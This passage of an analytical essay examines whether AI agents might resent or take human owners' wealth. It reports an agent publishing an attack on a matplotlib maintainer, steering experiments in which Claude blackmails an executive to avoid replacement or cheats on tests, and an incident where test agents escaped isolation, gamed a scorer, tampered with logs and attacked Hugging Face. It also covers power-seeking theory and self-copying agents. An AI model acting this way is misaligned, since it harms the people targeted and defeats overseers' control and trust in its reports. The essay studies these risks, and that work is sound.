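Hall and his co-authors call the follow-up preliminary. They accept that the agents were in a sense playing a role, and suggest that hard, thankless work leads a model to adopt the persona of people who write about such work. Some of the agents' writing also showed clear signs that the models had identified the situation as a study, which may limit how widely the results apply. Hall and his co-authors warn against sweeping conclusions from one early study, especially since the three models responded differently.

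The survey also measured only stated attitudes. No agent had the chance to take anything, and the experiment did not test whether a disaffected agent works worse. In a June interview, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall said his lab still wanted to connect the attitudes to behaviour. He gave the example of an agent that summarises the news every day, whose summaries might change as its politics did.

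### The agent that attacked a maintainer

One agent did act on something like a grievance, publicly and against a named person. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to the library (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that he did so because only human contributors could work on that issue.

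The agent, called MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words against Shambaugh. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent said that nothing was wrong with the code and that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It also accused him of gatekeeping.

The post is a clear example of grievance-like behaviour. It identified an injury, a culprit and a reason to think he had acted wrongly, which is roughly what Rawls requires of someone who claims to resent something. Its central factual claim, that Shambaugh had closed the request because it came from an AI agent, was correct.

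The source of the complaint is less clear. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity and found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that no human was typing, but a person could still have written the instructions beforehand. Shambaugh allowed that someone might have told the agent to retaliate against people who obstructed it, or that the behaviour might have developed from harmless instructions as the agent edited its own goals.

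The operator then came forward anonymously and, Shambaugh reports, presented the agent as a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he wanted to see whether such an agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran it on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and switched between several AI models, so it is difficult to blame any one of them for the post. The Decoder also reports that he apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it was published. He is a less reliable witness because he is anonymous and has an obvious interest in saying this, but nothing in these accounts contradicts him. 404 Media cautions that people overhype such agents, and that humans produced much of the apparent AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

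If the operator told the truth, an AI agent publicly attacked a person without anyone asking it to, but this would not show that it resented him. Shambaugh thinks the post was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and one can use a complaint as pressure without being angry, as Henry VIII's ministers did when they collected scandals about monks. The agent also sought acceptance for its code rather than anyone's money, and its target was a working volunteer, not an idle owner.

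In a later comment about who was responsible, the agent wrote that the operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident, and that it could act only within the parameters it had received. This has the form of one of Strawson's excuses. But the same comment stated that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh found the comment too confused to rely on much.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

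We can't tell from a blog post what happened inside the model that wrote it. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that correspond to emotions. They compiled 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which characters experience each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each word, which they call an emotion vector.

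To check that these patterns track more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers used prompts that differed only in a number. A user says he has taken some Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grows stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, before Claude starts its reply.

They next tested whether the patterns affect behaviour, using a method called steering. In its simplest form, steering changes the model's internal activity h by adding a multiple of an emotion vector v:

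h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative α weakens it. If behaviour changes as α changes, the pattern helps cause the behaviour.

In one test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. Anthropic says the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

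This is much stronger evidence of a working state than the overwork survey, but the state is desperation. Alex wants to avoid replacement and the executive wants to carry it out, and that conflict of interest explains the blackmail even if nobody has wronged Alex. Anger comes closer to resentment. A moderate amount made blackmail more common, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the entire company, which left it with nothing to bargain with.

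The "angry" pattern also appeared in a case unrelated to how anyone treated Claude. A user asked for help keeping young, low-income people engaged with a product because they tended to spend heavily, and the pattern stayed active throughout the model's reasoning about the request. Strawson distinguishes resentment, which people feel on their own behalf, from indignation, which they feel on behalf of others, and the pattern in this case looks more like indignation. An AI system could perhaps similarly side with people who own no shares, without any grievance of its own.

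#### How much the patterns amount to

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how much one can conclude from finding such patterns. It uses static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. Averaging these lists over a story ignores word order and involves nothing anyone would call a mind. Yet the averages were enough to identify the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. These results were for new topics and for stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion.

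Detecting a "desperate" pattern in a model's activity may thus show little more than that the model knows what desperate stories sound like. The test used newly generated stories, because Anthropic had not released its own, and it did not cover steering. Knowing what words mean would not by itself lead a model to blackmail anyone, so the steering results are the main evidence.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that steering changes what Claude does but deny that this makes the patterns emotions. In their view, an emotion involves both interpreting a situation in light of what matters to someone and reorganising how that person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. They grant that Claude does some of the interpreting, but they doubt even this because brain studies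 find that the same emotion produces quite different activity across people and occasions, whereas Anthropic found one consistent pattern per emotion.

They find no reorganisation. They argue that each pass through the network has the same fixed structure, and that an emotion pattern influences the output just as any other feature of the context would. They do not require an emotion to involve a body or conscious feeling. They count a frightened crowd's fear as an emotion, even though the crowd has no single body, because the whole group's attention narrows and its decisions speed up. They would accept the same kind of evidence from a language model.

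Their argument about reorganisation rests on how such networks are built, and they did not measure whether steering changes a model's attention. A fixed structure does not settle this, because these networks recalculate how much each word should count for every text. But their demand for lasting change is a serious obstacle for any claim that Claude resents people. The Russian peasants of 1861 stayed angry, whereas Anthropic itself found that the patterns in Claude are mostly local. They reflect the emotion that matters for the text at hand. While Claude writes a story, they may follow a character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to Claude's own.

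The patterns also do not clearly belong to Claude. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes separate representations for the speaker's emotion and the other party's, a distinction that resentment would require. But the representations for the present speaker overlap with those that researchers extracted from stories about third persons. The paper concludes that the strongest evidence so far concerns concepts of emotions, not complete artificial emotions.

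### Second-hand grievances

The simplest explanation of all these results is that the models reproduce what people have written. Hall had considered this before the experiment began. He told Gilson that models learn from large amounts of Reddit, where people complain about late-stage capitalism, and that boring, thankless tasks might lead an agent to draw on those threads. Anthropic explains the emotion patterns in its models in a similar way. To predict the next words of an angry customer, a model has to learn what angry customers write. When developers later train it to play an assistant, it fills gaps in the role with what it has learned about people.

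This explanation accounts well for the vocabulary and for why an overworked text summariser would express support for restructuring society. It accounts less well for the pay result. People on Reddit complain about unfair pay at least as much as about pointless revisions, so a model that echoed them should have reacted to the coin flip too. Perhaps the model was told about pay too late and too briefly to react. Still, the explanation does not predict which grievances a model will pick up, so researchers would have to test reactions to rents directly.

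A grievance that an agent only imitates can still guide what it does, and so affect other people. Hall and his co-authors suggest that imitated political views might influence the decisions of agents that assess insurance claims, shortlist job applicants or draft budgets. The overwork experiment provides no evidence that this happens. The steering experiments do show that something a model learned from human stories can change how often it blackmails or cheats, and Shambaugh had to deal with a real blog post, whatever caused it.

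An AI workforce whose output went to human shareholders would be in a situation that people have written about at length, including in Tocqueville's account of the peasants, a century and a half of socialist pamphlets, and many novels about robots that rebel against their makers. Models could draw on this material, but they could equally draw on stories of loyal servants, or on the far larger body of writing in which people grumble and go back to work, as Gemini 3 Pro's note recommended.

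Developers also influence what a model imitates, more than any landlord could influence his tenants. They choose the training text and then train the assistant's character. Anthropic found that this later training made the "gloomy" and "broody" patterns more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the "exasperated" pattern less active. The company suggests including more examples of people who stay composed under pressure in the training text. Operators can also delete the notes that one instance leaves for the next. But Hall and his co-authors warn that few people read these notes closely and that heavy filtering may make the agents less useful.

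Training a model not to complain is riskier. Anthropic warns that this may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to hide them. In a programming test that no honest solution could pass, steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more often, and in some cases its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, with no signs of distress.

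## Misaligned agents that would take wealth because it is useful

The best-known argument that AI systems might seize human wealth leaves anger out altogether. It starts from an agent with some goal, which may be as harmless as proving theorems. Money, computers and electricity would help the agent, and human owners have a great deal of all three. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that it can't fully achieve with the resources it has.
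2. More resources would bring it closer to that goal.
3. Human wealth is among the cheapest resources it could get.
4. Nothing in its goals or its circumstances stops it from taking that wealth.

Suppose an accident of training gives a pension fund's investment agent the goal of proving as many theorems as possible. More chips would let it prove more theorems, and it already has access to fund money that could buy them. If it gives no weight to the pensioners' interests and has nothing to lose by taking the money, it will take it to buy chips. It needs no opinion of the pensioners to do this, and it would act the same way whether they were retired nurses or heirs to a steel company.

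### Why wealth would help with almost any goal

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals need careful design, because almost any advanced system will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

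In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the idea in more general terms. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some things would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most of them do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want.

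Bostrom also writes that an intelligent alien from a social species might have evolved "a resentment of free-riders", but that an artificial mind need not care about such things. An AI system could therefore take a shareholder's wealth without caring whether he had earned it. Bostrom wrote this before language models began to imitate human complaints, but his argument doesn't depend on whether they do.

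Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources after it has reached that goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less to its expected success than the last, but an agent that maximises expected success will keep checking as long as using the resources has no downside and it has no better option.

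Acquiring resources usually takes time or effort, though. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. So the first two premises hold easily for open-ended goals, such as proving as many theorems as possible, but much less easily for goals with a deadline or a natural end.

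Bostrom's examples give little support to the premise that human wealth is cheap. He expects a superintelligent system without rivals to send self-copying spacecraft to other stars, since a single successful probe could give it access to much of the observable universe. A portfolio of shares is worth little by comparison, although he adds that humans are also physical resources and possibly threats.

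For an agent that can't build spacecraft, nearly all the data centres, power stations and bank balances within reach belong to people or their governments. But it also has more to fear from the police, its developer and other AI systems. Human wealth therefore seems most attractive to the agents that people have the best chance of stopping. Bostrom grants that agents without cheap technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may often find that acquiring more is not worthwhile.

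### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and his co-authors tried to turn this intuition into mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), they model an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward. They define the power that a state s gives the agent as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because power concerns the future, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

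Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in the room. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a patient agent can expect 3/4 in the room, the average of the highest of three such numbers, and only 1/2 if it lets itself be shut down.

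The theorems generalise this. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Money fits this pattern because someone with 10,000 euros can buy everything that someone with 100 euros can, and much more. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

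They don't prove the conjecture, and one of their appendices shows that seeking power can be a detour. In their example, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is more likely to be the best move.

### Useful things that are not worth taking

Gallow accepts that wealth would be useful to many agents but denies that they would therefore pursue it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his own aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time more than the money and would probably fail. An argument about whether agents will pursue wealth has to account for what they would give up to get it and how likely they are to succeed.

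Gallow rejects some people's answer that a superintelligent agent would find the drawbacks of any action minor. He argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody who claims ignorance of the agent's desires can assume that the drawbacks would be minor. He also mentions the drawback that having more options than others may make the others resentful, which reverses the usual story of AI systems resenting idle owners.

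To see what remains of the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. He finds that her choices are biased towards keeping her present desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

For the bias about chance, Gallow measures how concentrated an action's possible results are by taking the square root of the sum of their squared probabilities. This gives 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. If Sia's desires are normally distributed, actions that score higher on this measure are more likely to be the best for her. The results of seizing a fortune depend on what the owners, the courts and the army do next, so this bias may well count against it.

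The preference for later choices is more useful to Bostrom's side. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, today's has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. Gallow warns that this is a bias towards choices, not resources. But in an economy where almost everything has a price, money is the usual way to get more choices. Part of his analysis also covers one-off decisions, where Sia would have no later chance to spend a fortune, so it isn't surprising that she shows no interest in one.

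David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the theorems more strongly. He replaces the shutdown state in Turner's model with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either people could distract dangerous agents by offering them enough sheep to count, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are worth about the same to it. In the second case, the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to what the agent will do. This is a good objection to any argument based on the sheer number of things that money can buy, because an agent that cares about none of them gains nothing from the money.

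Thorstad's other main point is that someone who finds money useful may have other goals that stop them from stealing it. He would find money useful himself, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Misalignment alone doesn't remove such scruples. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten their savings. For an agent to rob people, it must give their interests far too little weight, or value something else so highly that their interests hardly count.

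He mainly argues against the claim that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity, and most of us would agree that doing so requires extreme goals. Taking the wealth of some owners doesn't require goals that extreme. The pension fund's agent could divert 2% of the assets into computing time without wanting to rule people.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis than Gallow or Thorstad does. He models an agent's situation as the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery gives a probability for each possible outcome. More of an all-purpose resource, such as money or computing power, can expand this set in every direction. He proves that any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will then prefer the larger set, and will accept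 at least a small risk to get it. This is good support for the premise that more resources help, though Tarsney admits that no real resource helps with every goal.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent could be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can give one outcome of its choice a 60% chance, with the other two at 20% each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 0.8 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome expects 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so neither position gives more power to agents in general.

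An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid a few bad outcomes, and being shut down for theft could be one of them. An agent that finds nearly every outcome unsatisfactory has more reason to take that risk. Nobody can tell which kind would be more common among AI systems without knowing something about the goals that training produces.

Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would satisfy almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out things an agent may want. He also points out that one party's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever the others suggest, each has complete control over the toppings. The wealth of idle owners is less like this, because two parties can't both spend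 the same dividend.

### A contest over a fortune

The cost of taking wealth and the cost of defending it can go into one model. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a simple contest to study how much people spend on winning favours from the state. Here an AI and a human owner contest a fortune worth V. The AI puts in an effort x and the owner an effort y, and each gets a share in proportion to its effort. A unit of effort costs the AI a and the owner h, so they end up with

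AI: V·x/(x + y) − a·x

Owner: V·y/(x + y) − h·y

Each chooses the effort that is best given what the other does. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

V·y/(x + y)² = a and V·x/(x + y)² = h

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x/y = h/a, so the AI's share is h/(a + h). Both sides spend the same amount, V·ah/(a + h)². The results for V = 100 and h = 1 are as follows.

| AI's cost per unit of effort | Each side spends | AI's share | AI nets | Owner nets |
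|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 90.9 | 82.6 | 0.8 |

If the AI can do ten units of work for the price of one human unit, an owner fighting to keep wealth of 100 spends 8.3 and keeps 9.1 on average. The owner and the AI would both do better if the owner handed over 85 without a fight.

In the model, weak defence, represented by a high h, attracts the AI. The model has no term for resentment or for whether the owner deserves his income, so "idle" means something different here from what it meant in Tocqueville's France. A surgeon who works seventy hours a week but has a badly protected account is a better target than an heir with good lawyers.

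Owners who have stopped working may still be easier to rob than others. If machines run the banks, courts and police, the owners will know little about how to defend their property without those machines. An agent may also spare an engineer because she keeps its power supply running, but it loses nothing when an idle shareholder goes bankrupt.

The model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it gives the owner no initial advantage in the contest for the fortune. Real owners begin with legal title and can hire AI systems of their own. If loyal machines also lowered the owner's cost to 0.1, each side would again get half, but the owner's wealth would then depend on how loyal those machines were.

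The AI's motive wouldn't change what the owners lose. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect part of the gains.

#### When the AI stays out

So far, the AI has nothing to lose but its effort. Suppose that entering the contest brings a probability q that someone catches it, and that it then loses F, perhaps because its developer shuts it down. It enters only if

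V·(h/(a + h))² > q·F

With a = 0.1, the left side is 82.6. If the AI would lose 400 from a shutdown, in the same units as the fortune, it does not try to take the fortune once its chance of being caught is above about 21%. If trying would also mean giving up honest work worth 30, the threshold falls to about 13%.

A fixed penalty gives an AI that enters anyway no reason to hold back, because it risks the same penalty for a small theft as for a large one. A penalty that grows with effort works more like a tax. An expected penalty of 0.4 per unit of effort would raise the AI's cost per unit from 0.1 to 0.5, and the owner would net 11.1 instead of 0.8.

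In this model, resentment hardly affects how much an AI takes, but it makes the AI much harder to deter. If the AI counts every euro the owner loses as an extra half-euro for itself, its share rises only from 91% to 94%, but the largest expected penalty it will accept rises from 83 to 132.

### Whether a powerful AI would leave humans a small share

Penalties work only against an AI that someone can punish. If an AI had near-absolute power, owners would have to rely on its goals. Some people hope that such an AI would already have so much that it wouldn't bother to take the little that humans need.

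Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of disaster from AI for about two decades, argued against this hope in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky put the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, at 170 billion dollars, and the same fraction of that is about 77 dollars. Arnault won't give you 77 dollars just because he can afford it. Likewise, an AI that wanted all the energy it could get would have a use for the Earth's share too.

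The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others argue instead that an AI might spare humans because they need so little. If sparing them took less than a billionth of what the AI has, an AI that cared about them only very slightly might do it. A system that learned from human writing could plausibly care that much. Similarly, most people think little about beetles, but some countries protect a few rare ones.

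Yudkowsky's comparison is a good reply to anyone who relies on the AI's abundance alone. It is weaker against Christiano, because rich people do give small sums to causes they care about a little. The two disagree mainly about which goals training produces. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him doubt that training would give an AI even slight concern of the right kind. The AI might, for example, be satisfied with something that resembles people in a few respects and doesn't need a planet.

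Even if Christiano is right, an AI's slight concern for humans would do little to protect a large fortune. In the contest above, an AI that counted each euro the owner lost as a cost of one cent would take 90.8% instead of 90.9%. His argument works best if the AI cares much more about whether people have enough to eat than about whether they keep their shares. Humans would then survive but lose their wealth, much as Childeric III lived on in a monastery after he was deposed.

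### Agents that broke into Hugging Face for a test score

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a very difficult cybersecurity test, each in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

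Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI to find out why the agents had done it. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, the agents had within four hours developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the reconstructed motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked.

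This case fits most of the argument well. The agents had a goal that they couldn't reach by honest means, and they expected something on the computers of another company, Hugging Face, to help. Neither the rules of the test nor the company's rights stopped them. They had no quarrel with Hugging Face, and the investigators could explain their behavior without one.

One transcript, quoted in a Common Dreams opinion piece, does mention fairness. An agent was considering whether to end its own run early so that the others could learn something from it, and it wrote that "continuity and fairness" were reasons to do so. It was referring to what it owed the other agents, and it didn't accuse anyone of wronging it.

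The same piece quotes an agent that wrote, "This would be powerful, but is it ethical and in scope for my task?", but the cheating continued. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for good moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models won't pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. But a model that can state an ethical worry may still act against it during a long task that is scored at the end.

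At least one agent did act on such a worry. According to the version of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, it judged another agent's activity malicious and decided not to take part. So the premise that nothing stands in the way can fail for one agent while it holds for hundreds of others in the same test.

The transcripts are imperfect evidence of motive, since noze reports that agents had falsified 7% of the ones investigators examined. The agents were also trying to get a higher score, which is very different from trying to get money. And they were taking a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was much closer to their assigned work than embezzlement would be for an agent managing a pension fund.

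Developers have also tried to estimate how likely their models are to act on goals of their own. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe in this way to be very low but not quite negligible. That estimate is more than a year old and concerns a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. It also covers only catastrophes, so a model that would quietly take 2% of a pension fund could still pass such an assessment.

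## Competitive selection for agents that acquire more

Competitive selection can make agents behave much like the pension fund's agent that buys chips with other people's money, even if they have neither a goal nor a plan. If an investment firm runs a hundred trading agents and every month replaces the worst ten with copies of the best ten, after a few years its agents will probably be good at getting money, whether or not any of them has that goal.

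In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to selection. Evolution has long produced selfish and aggressive creatures, he points out, whereas the argument from instrumental reasons rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. He still thinks AI is some way from evolving like this, mainly because people decide which systems get copied.

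### Firms that survive without trying to

Economists used to explain what firms do by assuming that firms maximise profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can maximise profits when the future is uncertain, because every choice has a range of possible results. He argued that economists could do without the assumption, because only firms that make profits survive, whatever their owners were trying to achieve.

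Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only people still travelling are on that road. They chose it by luck, though an observer might admire their foresight.

Another of his examples is close to the question of AI and work. In it, wages rise and every businessman says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used more machinery per worker now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. Cheap AI could shift work from people to machines in the same way, even if no manager decided to replace anyone.

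Alchian argues that profits go to firms that are better than their actual rivals, as a race has a winner "even if all the competitors loaf". If all the AI agents in a market are restrained, restraint therefore puts none of them at a disadvantage until a less restrained agent enters. Alchian also warns that long survival can be due to chance. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins all day, and each pair stopped once its players had equal wins again, more than a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An AI agent with a long run of profits may likewise have no trait worth copying.

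### Whether the conditions for selection hold for AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies this way of thinking to AI. It uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ (variation), later versions resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds spread faster than others (differential success). Where all three hold, natural selection occurs, in software as much as in animals. We can ask whether they hold for AI models, for deployed agents (a model together with its instructions, tools and saved notes), and for firms that AI systems might run.

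Variation is the easiest condition to meet. Even if a few developers supply most of the leading models, one model can run in thousands of agents with different instructions. Hendrycks imagines that most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while some less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule has more options and will generally do better when breaking the law would be profitable. AI-run firms would presumably vary at least as much.

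Models are less certain to retain traits from one generation to the next. Hendrycks counts any resemblance between generations as retention, including reused designs and training data. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, since it normally works by adding up many small changes. An accidental tendency to acquire money might not survive a redesign.

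Alchian treats imitation as the counterpart of heredity for firms. Managers copy whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which part worked. Deployed agents can pass on their traits more faithfully, because an operator can copy a successful agent's instructions and notes exactly. In the overwork experiment, such notes carried attitudes from one instance to the next.

Some models, agents and firms succeed more than others, but success means something different for each. A model spreads when customers use it and its developer builds a successor, which may happen because it is cheap and polite. An agent spreads when operators renew it. A firm's success is much the same thing as acquiring wealth, so selection for acquisition should be strongest among firms. Selection should also work faster on agents than on models. A developer that releases two major models a year takes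 25 years to produce fifty generations, while an operator who replaces agents every week takes about a year.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at the expense of others. The systems need not intend this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, spreads by making infected ants climb blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them, and it does so without ill will. Similarly, AI systems tied into a company's daily operations are harder to switch off, so people will switch them off less often than other systems. They then become more common even if they have no desire to survive.

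### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose 1% of agents are of an acquisitive kind whose copies increase by 20% each generation, while all other agents increase by 10%. If p is the acquisitive agents' share after t generations, then

p/(1 − p) = (1/99) · (1.20/1.10)ᵗ

They make up half the population when the left side reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.10), or about 53 generations. The change is hard to notice for a long time, since their share is still only about 8% after 25 generations.

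If developers find and remove a tenth of the acquisitive agents in each generation, that group grows by only 8% (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08). The others grow by 10%, so the acquisitive share shrinks.

| Acquisitive agents removed each generation | Share after 50 generations | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| One in twenty | 5.7% | 26% | 93% |
| One in ten | 0.40% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

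To prevent acquisitive agents from taking over the population, developers need to catch about one in twelve of them. Catching fewer only delays the takeover. If developers catch one in twenty, acquisitive agents still reach half the population after about 129 generations.

The number of acquisitive agents can also grow while their share of the population falls. If developers remove one in ten each generation, acquisitive agents make up only 0.16% of the population after 100 generations, but there are about 2,200 times as many of them as at the start. Developers would have to remove more than one in six to reduce their number. The honesty of most agents does not protect someone whose savings are managed by an acquisitive one.

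### Who does the selecting

The same three conditions hold in both versions of the example, but the outcome differs because in one version somebody removes agents for being acquisitive. Boudry and Friederich's objection to Hendrycks centres on this kind of selection. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Hendrycks infers selfishness from examples of blind selection in the wild, but his definition of selection also covers breeding, where the result depends on what the breeder wants.

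By this standard, AI models are still domesticated. People decide which models to develop and release, and GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers and buyers also have good reasons to select for obedience, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product, and one that steals from strangers might also steal from its owner.

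But a buyer mainly needs an agent that obeys him. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious towards others, and that an army might select AI systems for how lethal they are. A fund manager could prefer an agent that never touches the fund's money but is ruthless with everyone else's. Selection by buyers therefore protects those who choose and supervise their agents well. An idle owner who lets one AI adviser choose another gets less of this protection.

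In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolving AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The three researchers want AI reproduction to remain under complete and centralised human control.

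Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex systems only by the behavior they see, so they may miss rare but disastrous failures. If an agent steals nothing in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that it steals in fewer than about 3 cases per 1,000, so a million copies could still commit many thefts.

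They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but it matters because an agent that can copy itself no longer needs a buyer or developer to select it. Their case for urgency otherwise rests mostly on expert intuition and the principle of taking precautions against very large harms before the evidence is complete.

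An agent that understood how people select it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would only do this to protect selfish aims it already had, so the argument is circular. This fairly answers the claim that selection alone produces selfishness. It is less reassuring if the unwanted aims have another source, as with the agents that tampered with logs to get a better test score. Boudry and Friederich don't claim to rule out such cases, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time would be a grave danger.

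### Models that learned to win customers

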